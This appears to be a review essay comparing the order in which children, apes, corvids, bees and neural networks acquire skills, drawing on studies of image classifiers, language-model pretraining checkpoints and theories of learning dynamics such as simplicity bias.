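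At two, the children and apes did about equally well on the physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes were still at their two-year-old level. On the social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and the gap then widened. Wobber and colleagues also followed 44 young apes for three years and found support for the same patterns.

According to *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, human infants follow a person's gaze by six months and can follow it around a barrier by twelve. Chimpanzees develop the first skill at about thirteen months and the second between two and three years, so the order is the same in both species. But if chimpanzees are more than a year behind on the harder gaze skill and roughly level with humans on hidden objects, then the two species acquire the combined set of social and physical skills in different orders.

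*Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses one possible reason. Human babies' minds develop quickly, but their motor skills develop slowly. A young chimpanzee can explore by itself, while a baby who cannot yet move around has little to do but watch its carers. If that is right, a delay in one domain speeds up development in another by changing what the learner experiences.

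The social comparison is doubtful because researchers often test apes and children differently. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists a series of studies and finds that none used the same procedures for both groups. In one, the experimenters could not teach the children to point, so they let the children put their hands on a handprint, while the apes had to point through a hole in a plexiglas barrier. Wobber and colleagues kept most of their procedures identical, but in some tasks only the apes sat behind mesh, and the apes always had to read the gaze or goals of humans, not other apes. These differences could have made the apes look slower to develop social skills than they are with each other.

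### Can species be ranked by infant age?

George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, published the classic ranking in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883). He arranged mental abilities on a scale and matched each level to a group of animals and to the age of a human infant. These are some of his levels:

| Ability | Animals | Infant's age |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Starfish and their relatives | 1 week |
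| Reason | Crabs and other higher crustaceans | 14 weeks |
| Recognising persons | Reptiles, octopuses and squid | 4 months |
| Communicating ideas | Ants, bees and wasps | 5 months |
| Understanding words, dreaming | Birds | 8 months |
| Using tools | Monkeys and elephants | 12 months |
| A vague sense of morality | Apes and dogs | 15 months |

Romanes relied heavily on anecdotes, and few of these pairings would hold up in a proper test. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell (1969) objected to the whole idea of such a series in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. Psychologists of their time were still ranking fish, pigeons, rats, cats and monkeys as steps in the evolution of human intelligence, even though monkeys did not descend from cats, or rats from pigeons. Living species are at the tips of a branching tree, and a pigeon's ancestors have been evolving for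 as long as a human's.

This objection removes the evolutionary reason to expect a ladder, but species could still be ranked by performance if those that pass the hard tests always pass the easier ones too. Experiments can test whether they do.

Güntürkün and colleagues looked at five areas in which researchers had tested primates, corvids (the crow family) and pigeons in similar ways. They also compared the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. A chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion neurons in its pallium, a raven has 1.2 billion, and a pigeon has about one-seventeenth as many as a raven.

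Despite these differences, the corvids did as well as the apes in all five areas. The pigeons matched primates in three: short-term memory, number, and telling written words from meaningless strings of letters. In the number experiment, monkeys and pigeons learned to put displays of one to four items in order. Both could then order displays of up to nine items about equally well. The pigeons did worse at recognising themselves in a mirror, and Güntürkün and colleagues judged them worse at object permanence because ring doves, their close relatives, stop at Stage 4. No single infant age describes a pigeon, because it is probably level with a baby of about ten months on one scale and does something no baby can do on another.

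But the pigeons needed far more trials than the monkeys to learn the number task, and they transfer what they learn to new material less easily. In all three areas where they did well, they were also compared mainly with monkeys. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that more neurons may not be necessary for an ability but may make it quicker to learn and more flexible.

The use of monkeys as the comparison may matter less than it seems. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* gave baboons and long-tailed macaques tests that earlier researchers had used with apes and toddlers. The monkeys performed at a broadly similar level to the apes despite their smaller brains.

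Insects are harder to place on any developmental scale. A honeybee's brain has roughly a million neurons. Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) showed bees a colour at the entrance to a maze and rewarded them for choosing the same colour inside. The bees then applied the rule to patterns they had never seen, and also transferred it from smells to colours. Sylvain Alem and colleagues (2016) got bumblebees to pull strings to drag artificial flowers out from under a transparent sheet, which is a Stage 4 behaviour in the raven study. Very few bees worked this out unaided. Most needed step-by-step training or had to watch another bee, and they may have learned only that pulling brings the flower closer. Ranking animals by tests passed would put such a bee level with an eight-month-old baby, though the two may have little else in common.

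### The case for a general difference in capacity

Other researchers think a real ranking underlies this uneven pattern. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that species differ mainly in how much information they can hold and pass between mental systems in a given time. They expect other animals to have some success at almost everything humans do, but to learn more slowly and fail when a task requires keeping many things in mind.

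Some of their best evidence comes from tasks with arbitrary objects, where special adaptations should not help. In one, the subject has to pick the odd one out of three objects. Children aged three to five reached 90 per cent correct after about 200 trials, chimpanzees after about 2,200 and monkeys after about 3,500. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. In a test of memory for lists, pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans.

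Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how having more memory could give a species a new kind of ability. A learner has to hold four items in mind at once to notice that ABBA and CDDC follow the same rule. They used a computer model that searches for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence itself, so the model can only memorise. Once it can hold more than four or five items, it starts to find rules that also apply to longer sequences. A species that can't hold that many items would miss the rule however long it trained.

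If this is right, limits on working memory could produce both orders. Working memory grows as children age and differs between species, so children would pass tasks that require more of it later, and fewer species would pass them. These limits could also explain why corvids do as well as many primates, since the neurons in corvids' small brains are very densely packed.

*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* challenges the theory, pointing out that studies of sequence memory mostly compared animals with adult humans, whose culture has trained them in counting, reading and music. Young children might do no better than other primates. This objection does not apply to the odd-one-out task, which included children as young as three.

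The uneven gap between apes and children is harder to explain. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) summarises a 2007 comparison by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, in which children aged two and a half matched chimpanzees averaging ten years old on physical tasks but did much better on social ones. If the children's advantage were general, it should have appeared in both. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others takes more capacity, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. That is possible, but hardly anyone has measured how much capacity each task requires, and without those measurements the theory can fit almost any pattern.

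Jacobs and colleagues tested the link to neurons directly in their thirteen species. The highest sensorimotor stage a species reached correlated at 0.66 with the number of neurons in its pallium, but had no significant correlation with brain mass. However, they tried six brain measures, and the pallium result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The correlation also has large exceptions. Grey langurs have an estimated 2.3 billion neurons in the pallium, nearly twice as many as ravens, but ravens reach Stage 6 and grey langurs stop earlier.

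### What two kinds of brain can show

Birds help test the claim that the order is universal because their brains are organised differently from ours. A mammal's cortex is a layered sheet, while much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells. Jacobs and colleagues date the split between the two lineages to about 324 million years ago. Crows and babies still pass the object tasks in a similar order, so that order does not require a layered cortex.

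Bird and mammal brains may be more alike than they look. Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that nerve fibres in the sensory areas of pigeon and owl brains form a grid much like the layers and columns of a mammal's cortex. Both kinds of brain also learn by changing the strength of connections between neurons, and use dopamine to signal reward. They represent only a small part of the range of possible learning systems.

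How the similarity arose also matters. Rakoczy and Haun (2020), in *Comparative Cognition Between Children and Animals*, distinguish abilities that two species inherited from a common ancestor from those that evolved separately but serve the same function. Jacobs and colleagues favour a middle case, in which birds and mammals evolved advanced abilities independently but partly from the same developmental pathways. If so, crows and babies are not fully independent tests of whether the order depends on architecture. But the team's main evidence for shared pathways is the shared order, which overlapping tasks or similar surroundings could also produce.

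Tasks 8 and 10 are a more informative pair because neither contains the other. The crows passed task 10 first, the reverse of their order on the standard scale. Hoffmann and colleagues note that parakeets and two young rhesus monkeys did the same, and that a 1970 study found this order in human infants too. Testers who followed the scale would have biased the results toward task 8 coming first. The most likely explanation is that task 8 takes longer and so requires more sustained attention, which is limited in young animals. This is modest evidence that birds and mammals share an order that isn't built into the tasks, though it comes from a handful of animals. It also suggests that the order may depend as much on limits of attention and memory as on which concepts an animal forms first.

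## Do neural networks learn skills in the same order as one another?

Crows and babies differ in brain, body and upbringing, so when they learn skills in the same order, it is hard to tell why. Researchers who train neural networks can change one thing at a time. They can train two different networks on the same data, or train the same network twice from different random starting points, and check whether the order changes.

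### Image classifiers

*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020), the study that Turner cited, did this with networks that label photographs. The researchers trained many copies of each network, each with different random starting values and a different ordering of the photographs. After each pass through the training set, they recorded which photographs each copy labelled correctly.

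Hacohen and colleagues found that, through most of training, either nearly all the copies were right about a given photograph or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had learned independently of one another, then when each labelled 60 per cent of the photographs correctly, about 60 per cent of the copies would have been right about any given photograph. Once a copy got a photograph right, it also rarely got it wrong later. The copies must therefore have learned the photographs in much the same order.

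To compare designs, the researchers scored each photograph by how early the copies of a network learned it. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. ResNet-50's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of DenseNet, which makes about as many errors, and at 0.87 with those of AlexNet, an older design with nearly twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks trained on separate portions of a dataset also learned to classify a common set of test images in almost the same order.

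In some cases the shared order disappeared. Networks learned to sort artificial images of striped patches by angle and colour, but different copies learned the images in different orders. Copies that had to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds seemed to learn the points in quite independent orders. When Hacohen and colleagues gave real photographs random labels, the networks could still memorise every label, but each did so in its own order.

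So networks do not learn every kind of data in the same order as one another. The order also depends on the learning method. AdaBoost, an older method that adds up many simple classifiers, learned one set of photographs in an order that correlated with the networks' order at only 0.35. A shared order seems to require both a neural network and data with some natural structure, and Hacohen and colleagues could not find a real dataset that networks learned in different orders.

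All the photographs in a dataset belong to one task, though, so a network that recognises a clear photograph of a hamster before a blurred one is getting better at a single skill. Researchers need a separate test for each capability to find out whether capabilities emerge in a shared order.

### Grammar

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to this by giving language models 67 tests of English grammar. Each test has 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ on one point. For example, "The groups buy" is acceptable, but "The groups dislike" is not, because "dislike" needs an object. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

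At many points in training, Choshen and colleagues listed each model's accuracy on all 67 tests and correlated the lists from different models. The lists from four copies of a small model correlated very strongly from about 10,000 training steps, when the copies were still poor at predicting text. Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so the researchers compared them at points where they predicted text equally well. At those points, the lists from two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, had a correlation above 0.9.

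They also trained copies on web pages, film subtitles or news instead of Wikipedia and books. This lowered the agreement more than a different random start did, but the difference shrank as training went on. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words tended to be good at different parts of grammar than a neural network with the same average score. Choshen and colleagues concluded that neural language models develop along roughly one dimension, so a model's average score is enough to predict which parts of grammar it has learned.

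Correlated scores are weaker evidence that models learn skills in the same order than correlated emergence times are. Suppose two models both score 90 per cent on the same easy tests and 55 per cent on the same hard ones throughout training. Their scores correlate perfectly, but no skill has emerged during training, so there is no order to compare.

Some of the tests are also easy to pass without knowing much grammar. A model that knows only word frequencies gets a perfect score on seven of the 67. On one test, it only has to prefer "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" every time. Early in training, language models do well on a few such tests, then get worse as they start to use more of the sentence. An emergence time would record the early success, even though the models were only favouring common words and their scores later fell.

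### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Liu and colleagues tested a much wider range of skills and ranked them by when they emerged. They propose that skills emerge during pretraining in an order that is consistent across models, and that a skill built from simpler ones emerges after them. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis because the order resembles a curriculum, although nobody designed it.

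Their suite has 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, which chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines adding the ending with putting the word in capitals. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families whose developers publish checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360. Each model had about twenty checkpoints, covering training up to about a trillion tokens, or 300 billion for Pythia.

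They found roughly this order:

| Position | Kind of skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying | Repeat "gTpigTHK" |
| Early | Simple changes to letters, finding facts in a passage, working out whom a pronoun refers to | Turn "b" into "B" |
| Middle | Changing the form of a word, simple logic | Turn "child" into "children" |
| Later | Translation and knowledge of the world | Name the capital of Afghanistan |
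| Last | Arithmetic in several steps and more complex reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 |

With a pass mark of 80 per cent, ρ averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. These are some of the pairs:

| Models | Main difference | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | Size, by a factor of about two | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | Family and training data | 0.92 |
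| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | Crystal's training data had much more computer code | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | Size, by a factor of 13 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M | Size, family and training data | 0.64 |

Size seems to matter more than family or data. The 1B OLMo-2 model agrees much better with a Pythia model of similar size than with the largest model in its own family. Across the whole set, agreement averages 0.88 for pairs of models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and for pairs with at least 7 billion, but 0.75 for pairs of one small and one large model.

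This seems to conflict with the claim that the order is the same at every scale, but it may not mean that small models learn in a different sequence. A small model never learns many of the harder tasks, so they tie for last place, while a large model learns them one after another. The Pythia models' shorter training also creates ties, because a skill that another model learns at 500 billion tokens counts as never learned in Pythia. Comparing only the tasks that both models eventually learned would show how much these ties affect the 0.75 figure.

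### How far the agreement depends on the method

The models' learning orders match much less closely when a skill counts as learned once a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score. Raising that fraction from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the average ρ only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50. At 50 per cent, 16 of the 36 pairs of models have a ρ below 0.5, but all pairs among the three Pythia models still have a ρ of at least 0.75.

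If a model eventually gets nearly everything right on a task, half of its best score is close to 50 per cent, so the relative mark is nearly the same as a fixed mark of 50 per cent. The drop from 0.86 to 0.53 must therefore come from tasks that at least one model never masters, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to the relative mark itself. The models are similar in which tasks they can master, but much less similar in when they start to improve on the tasks that stay hard for them.

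Three of the logic tests also have only twelve questions, with answers such as true or false. A model that guessed would get at least ten right about 2 per cent of the time. Over twenty checkpoints, it would have roughly a one in three chance of passing at least once, if its guesses at each checkpoint were independent. Requiring a pass at three checkpoints in a row removes most of this luck, and the average ρ is still 0.79, so lucky passes can't explain the agreement.

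Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The text lists nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and the main table includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B. The more detailed tables cover nine models and 36 pairs, and give between 93 and 107 tasks per comparison, although the suite has only 91. The averages are similar with and without the tenth model, so these are probably bookkeeping errors, but anyone repeating the study would have to resolve them first.

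### Do composite skills come after their parts?

The hypothesis also predicts that a composite task will never emerge before the simple tasks it combines. Liu and colleagues report that this held in 54 of 76 cases, or 71 per cent. In 19 cases the composite task emerged before only one of its simple tasks, which they call a weak inversion. In the other three it emerged before both, which they call a strong inversion.

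The paper doesn't explain what the 76 cases are. There are 38 composites, and checking each in nine models would give 342 cases. Since 76 is twice 38, the count might include each composite under two conditions. It probably isn't a count of pairs of a composite and one part, because a single pair can't show a composite emerging before both parts.

The 54 successes may also include some easy ones. Twelve of the 38 composites require the model to write a word backwards, which most models never learned to do, and a composite that never emerges can't emerge too early. If the 76 cases include each composite twice, up to 24 of the successes could be of this kind. If all 24 were, the prediction would have held in only 30 of the remaining 52 cases.

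However, some of the inversions may come from how the tasks were built. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The simple version asks for the first letter of a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions ask for the first letter of a single word, after translating it or changing its case. The phrase may make the simple task harder, in which case that task isn't really part of the composite. A model has also probably seen many words in capitals and could learn "RUNNING" as a unit, without first learning to capitalise any word it is given.

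Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that models usually learn composite tasks after the simpler tasks that make them up. But there are many exceptions, so a model that succeeds at a composite task may still lack some of the simpler skills.

They also found traces of the order inside the models. For each task, they averaged a network's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar internal activity. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. The prediction was almost perfect for translating French into English capitals in one model, but much weaker for English into French capitals. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage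 points, so the composites seem to have something in common that their parts lack.

This method can reconstruct the learning curve of a skill that nobody tested during training, but it can't predict when a model will acquire a skill it still lacks. The method requires examples that the model already answers correctly, and it uses the other tasks' scores from the same point in the same training run.

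### Different architectures

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared transformers with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. These two keep a running summary of the text they have read, whereas a transformer looks back at the earlier words directly. They trained six copies of each architecture and gave all three architectures the same text at the same steps, so differences in data could not affect the result.

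One study compared the probabilities that language models gave to words in ordinary sentences with the predictions of several simple rules. All the models went through the same phases. At first they mainly predicted common words, whatever the context. Their predictions then resembled those based on counts of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five. From training step 80 onwards, the probabilities from models with different architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher.

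Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters also passed through these phases, as did GPT-2 models trained on different data. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later.

This is the best evidence that the order does not depend on the transformer architecture, but the phases describe how a model predicts words, not capabilities it can pass or fail a test of. The simple rules explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions early in training. They explained far less later, especially in the largest models, which began to do better than the others on standard tests of ability at the same time. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about two billion tokens. The results show that the three architectures begin in the same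 way, but they could still acquire skills such as translation and arithmetic in different orders.

### Different random starts

Liu and colleagues had only one training run of each model, so they could not measure how closely two runs of the same model would agree. That measurement would help readers interpret the other agreement figures. For example, if two runs of Pythia-410M agreed at only 0.85, its agreement of 0.88 with Pythia-1.4B would be as high as anyone could expect.

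van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provided the runs needed to find out. They trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, changing the random starting values and the way the text was shuffled. With the original runs, this made ten per size.

The runs were broadly alike. Most started to improve at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, and made most of their progress by step 100,000. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, suddenly got much worse partway through. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how much information about grammar and meaning they could read out of the networks' internal activity. These measurements over training correlated at 0.99 between model sizes. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since all the models start with almost no such information and then gain it.

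Agreement was lower on individual questions. On multiple-choice tests, two runs of the same language model agreed at a κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two runs can therefore reach the same score by getting different questions right. Image classifiers agreed much more closely on individual photographs, though the language models were small and probably guessed on many questions.

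van der Wal and colleagues did not rank skills by emergence time. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same runs to find out when particular skills appeared, and their results challenge the idea of a fixed timetable. In one task, a model sees a string of numbers that starts to repeat and has to supply the next one. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Among those that learned it, the skill appeared at very different points in training, even in models of the same size. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues found similar randomness in three other tasks, including working out from a sentence who is receiving something.

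If the timing of a skill varies this much, two runs of the same model could easily learn a pair of skills in opposite orders. How often this happens depends on how far apart the skills usually appear. Copying and multistep arithmetic are probably far enough apart to appear in the same order in almost every run, while the order of two kinds of translation might change often. Baherwani and colleagues don't report rankings, so their results are compatible with a ρ of 0.8 or more over many skills, but they fit less well with the idea that we can predict which skill a model will learn next.

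They also trained small transformers on an artificial task with sixteen parts. For each part, the network had to work out which three of sixteen binary digits determined one digit of the answer. Networks with different random starts learned the parts in different orders. The parts were all of the same type and about equally complex, so none should have been much easier than another. The striped patches and overlapping clouds that image classifiers learned in different orders may also have been about equally difficult. Perhaps networks learn things in the same order only when some are clearly easier than others.

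Deliberately ordering the training text is a bigger change than shuffling it at random. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* compared the grammar of models at the end of training after their text had been ordered in several ways. Ordering it by how varied the verbs were raised accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points on average, although the largest model (410 million parameters) gained nothing. Ordering it by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least five" by about 14 points. These differences were concentrated in a few parts of grammar. A skill that is sensitive to text order could therefore move up or down the ranking while most others stay where they are.

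### Larger models, reinforcement learning and other kinds of data

None of these studies ranks the skills of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by when it learns them. The largest model that Liu and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters, and they chose tasks simple enough for a one-billion-parameter model to solve eventually. A much larger model might learn most of these tasks between one checkpoint and the next. Ranking its skills would require harder tasks and more frequent checkpoints, but companies rarely publish checkpoints of their best models.

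The studies of language models also stop at the end of pretraining. Developers usually train their models further, often with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Pretraining exposes a model to many skills at once, but in reinforcement learning the developers decide which tasks to reward and when. If two companies start with the same pretrained model, and one rewards programming before long conversations while the other does the opposite, their models may learn those skills in different orders.

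The universal claim is hardest to support for data other than text. Hacohen and colleagues used photographs, but ranked them only within a single task. The language models all learned to predict text, and Michaelov and colleagues suspect that this shared task may be the main reason the models go through such similar phases. None of these studies compares a text model with one trained mainly on video or on movement through a space. Most of the tasks used so far wouldn't work for that comparison, because a model that has never seen writing can't, for example, turn "child" into "children". Researchers would need skills that both models could show, such as counting or predicting where a moving object will end up.

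## Why would learning produce a shared order?

Language models that learn from similar text acquire many skills in a similar order. Whether a robot or a child would share that order depends on what causes it. Researchers have studied four possible causes: a network may learn strong patterns before weak ones, frequent skills before rare ones, simple solutions before complex ones, or component skills before the skills that depend on them. All four could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about a learner with different data.

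### Strong patterns before weak ones

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the exact learning curve of a very simple network. It has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, with adjustable weights between each layer and the next. Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, which makes the network linear. The input might name an item, such as a canary, and the network has to predict the item's properties.

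A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links a group of items to a group of properties, and its strength, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. The network in effect represents each pattern by a product, a, of one weight before the hidden layer and one after it. Training changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, and the changes shrink as a approaches s:

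da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Here τ is a time constant, which is longer when the learning rate is lower. At first both weights are tiny, so a hardly grows. It then shoots up and levels off. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to grow from a₀ to a:

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at a₀ = 0.01, the stronger one reaches 90 per cent of its full strength when a = 3.6. The logarithm is then ln 3,591, or about 8.19, and dividing it by 2s = 8 gives t ≈ 1.0τ. The weaker one reaches 90 per cent when a = 0.9. Its logarithm is then about 6.79, and dividing by 2s = 2 gives t ≈ 3.4τ. When the stronger pattern reaches 90 per cent, the weaker one has reached only about 7 per cent.

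The network learns the two patterns at different times because it has a hidden layer. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares it with a network that has only a single set of weights, where all patterns approach full strength at the same relative speed. With the same starting value, both patterns would reach 90 per cent at about 2.3τ. So even this result depends on the architecture, although the data determine which pattern is stronger.

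### From animals and plants to birds and fish

The 2018 paper uses this result to explain how a network learns categories. One of its examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The patterns in these data, and the times at which they reach 90 per cent of full strength from a₀ = 0.01, are:

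| Pattern | Strength | Time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.1τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.4τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.4τ |

The animal–plant distinction is stronger because it involves all four items and helps predict more of their properties. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants before it separates the bird from the fish. Young children also tend to learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, a pattern psychologists call progressive differentiation.

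The network also makes a childlike mistake during training. Once it has begun to separate animals from plants, it treats flying as partly true of all animals, because one of the two animals it is trained on can fly. Its output for whether a salmon can fly rises from near 0 to about 0.3, then falls as it learns to distinguish the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's belief that worms have bones, which probably nobody taught them.

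The derivation assumes a low learning rate, small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs, and patterns that do not interfere with each other at the start. Simulations that began from ordinary small random weights still closely matched the formula. So did a network with a common kind of nonlinear unit, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this match probably depends on the problem. A language model breaks several of these assumptions, so the formula can suggest why its skills appear in some order but can't predict when each one will appear.

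Broad categories also come first only if they are the stronger patterns in the data. Saxe and colleagues changed the similarities between items so that categories at the level of "bird" and "fish" were very unlike each other. This made those categories the strongest patterns, so the theory predicts that a network would learn them first. They could make still narrower categories the strongest in the same way. This may help explain why people learn names such as "bird" more easily than "animal" or "robin", although that evidence comes from older children and adults, not babies.

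### Frequent skills before rare ones

Frequency already matters in the linear network, since each additional example of a pattern adds to the pattern's strength. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relies on frequency much more heavily. It supposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or hasn't learned. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. Some quanta help predict more of the data than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first.

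In their model, the kth quantum on the list is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If the training time for each quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the kth takes k^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. They estimated α at about 0.083 from how prediction error fell as Pythia models got larger. The tenth quantum would then take about 12 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 147 times.

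Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd or an even number. The tasks were equally complex, but the researchers made some much more common than others. Larger networks, and networks given more training data, learned more of the tasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. They learned each task fairly suddenly, even though their average error fell smoothly. Since the tasks hardly differed except in frequency, this is good evidence that the data alone can set the order.

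Michaud and colleagues have much weaker evidence from language. They took 10,000 words or word pieces that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same weights. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This tests whether skills have the expected range of frequencies, but not whether a model learns the frequent ones first.

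Most predictions also improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. This fits the quanta model if most predictions draw on many quanta, but it also fits gradual learning with no separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues treat the quanta as independent, but suggest that letting some depend on others might be more realistic.

A rival account differs more on timing than on order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model in which the time taken to learn the nth skill is proportional to n when training uses an optimiser that adapts the size of its steps. With α = 0.4, the value in the artificial tasks, the hundredth skill would take 100 times as long as the first, instead of about 630 times. A rare skill might therefore be learned much sooner than expected from its frequency, but still after a common one.

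### Simple solutions before complex ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an extreme example. Each training image paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture was enough to tell the two classes apart, but every network tested used only the digit, and changing the vehicle did not affect the networks' answers. Larger networks and networks trained by other methods had the same bias, though *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way of finding networks that do use the vehicles.

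"Simple" is harder to define. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions that aren't equivalent. For example, a function might be simple because its output changes slowly as its input changes, or because a short computer program can produce it. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) says the right measure may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights. If it does, the idea that learners pick up simple things first cannot by itself predict one order for every learner.

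*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes a definition of simplicity that applies to many architectures, in which a solution is simple if a network could produce it with few units. In an ordinary layered network, a unit is an artificial neuron. In an image network, it may be a small filter that scans the picture, and in a transformer it is an attention head, a component that selects which other words to use.

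One explanation for why networks learn simpler solutions first is that a large network can behave like a smaller one. If two neurons have identical weights, training changes them identically, so they keep acting as one neuron. A network that starts with very small weights first behaves almost as though it had one neuron, and improves until it does about as well as one neuron can. Its progress then slows near a saddle point, where small changes to the weights barely reduce the error even though better solutions exist. Eventually another neuron starts to contribute, the error drops, and the process repeats, so the network's solutions become more complex in steps.

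These steps have different causes in different architectures. In linear networks, they come from the data, because strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. In a simplified form of attention, they come from the random starting weights, because growth resembles dv/dt = v², which turns a small lead into a large one. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.04. Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus, because the leading units are more likely to start with similar values, whereas widening a linear network has little effect.

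Zhang and colleagues tested data in which every pattern had the same strength. The linear network learned all the patterns together after an initial plateau, while the attention network still learned in steps. Nothing in the data favors one pattern over another, so the order of those steps probably depends on chance. This would fit the varying orders that Baherwani and colleagues found for equally complex parts of a task.

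The mathematics covers mainly two-layer networks with small starting weights. Large random starting weights usually remove the steps, and some types of unit probably don't produce them even with small weights. Zhang and colleagues found similar steps in simulations of several deeper networks, but only conjecture about how the explanation extends to them. In their theory, the order also depends mostly on the data. The theory predicts that a network will first find the best solution available to one unit, but that solution for sorting photographs has little to do with the one for predicting text.

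*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes the role of data more explicit. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner tries to minimise the combined length of a rule and a list of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to write down and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a complex rule takes 110 bits and leaves 0.3. The simple rule gives the shorter total up to 500 examples, after which the complex rule does. In experiments on partly artificial data, networks switched from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order this trade-off predicts. In a dataset where a shortcut does not work, a learner has no reason to learn it first, however simple it is.

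A network could be biased towards simple functions even before training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work that estimated which functions would result from choosing a network's weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training examples. The functions that came up most often also tended to be the ones that training produced. *SimBa* (2024) attributes part of the bias to common components of modern networks, such as layers that control the size of signals. But *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks with specialised units that are biased towards complex functions, so not all networks are biased towards simplicity.

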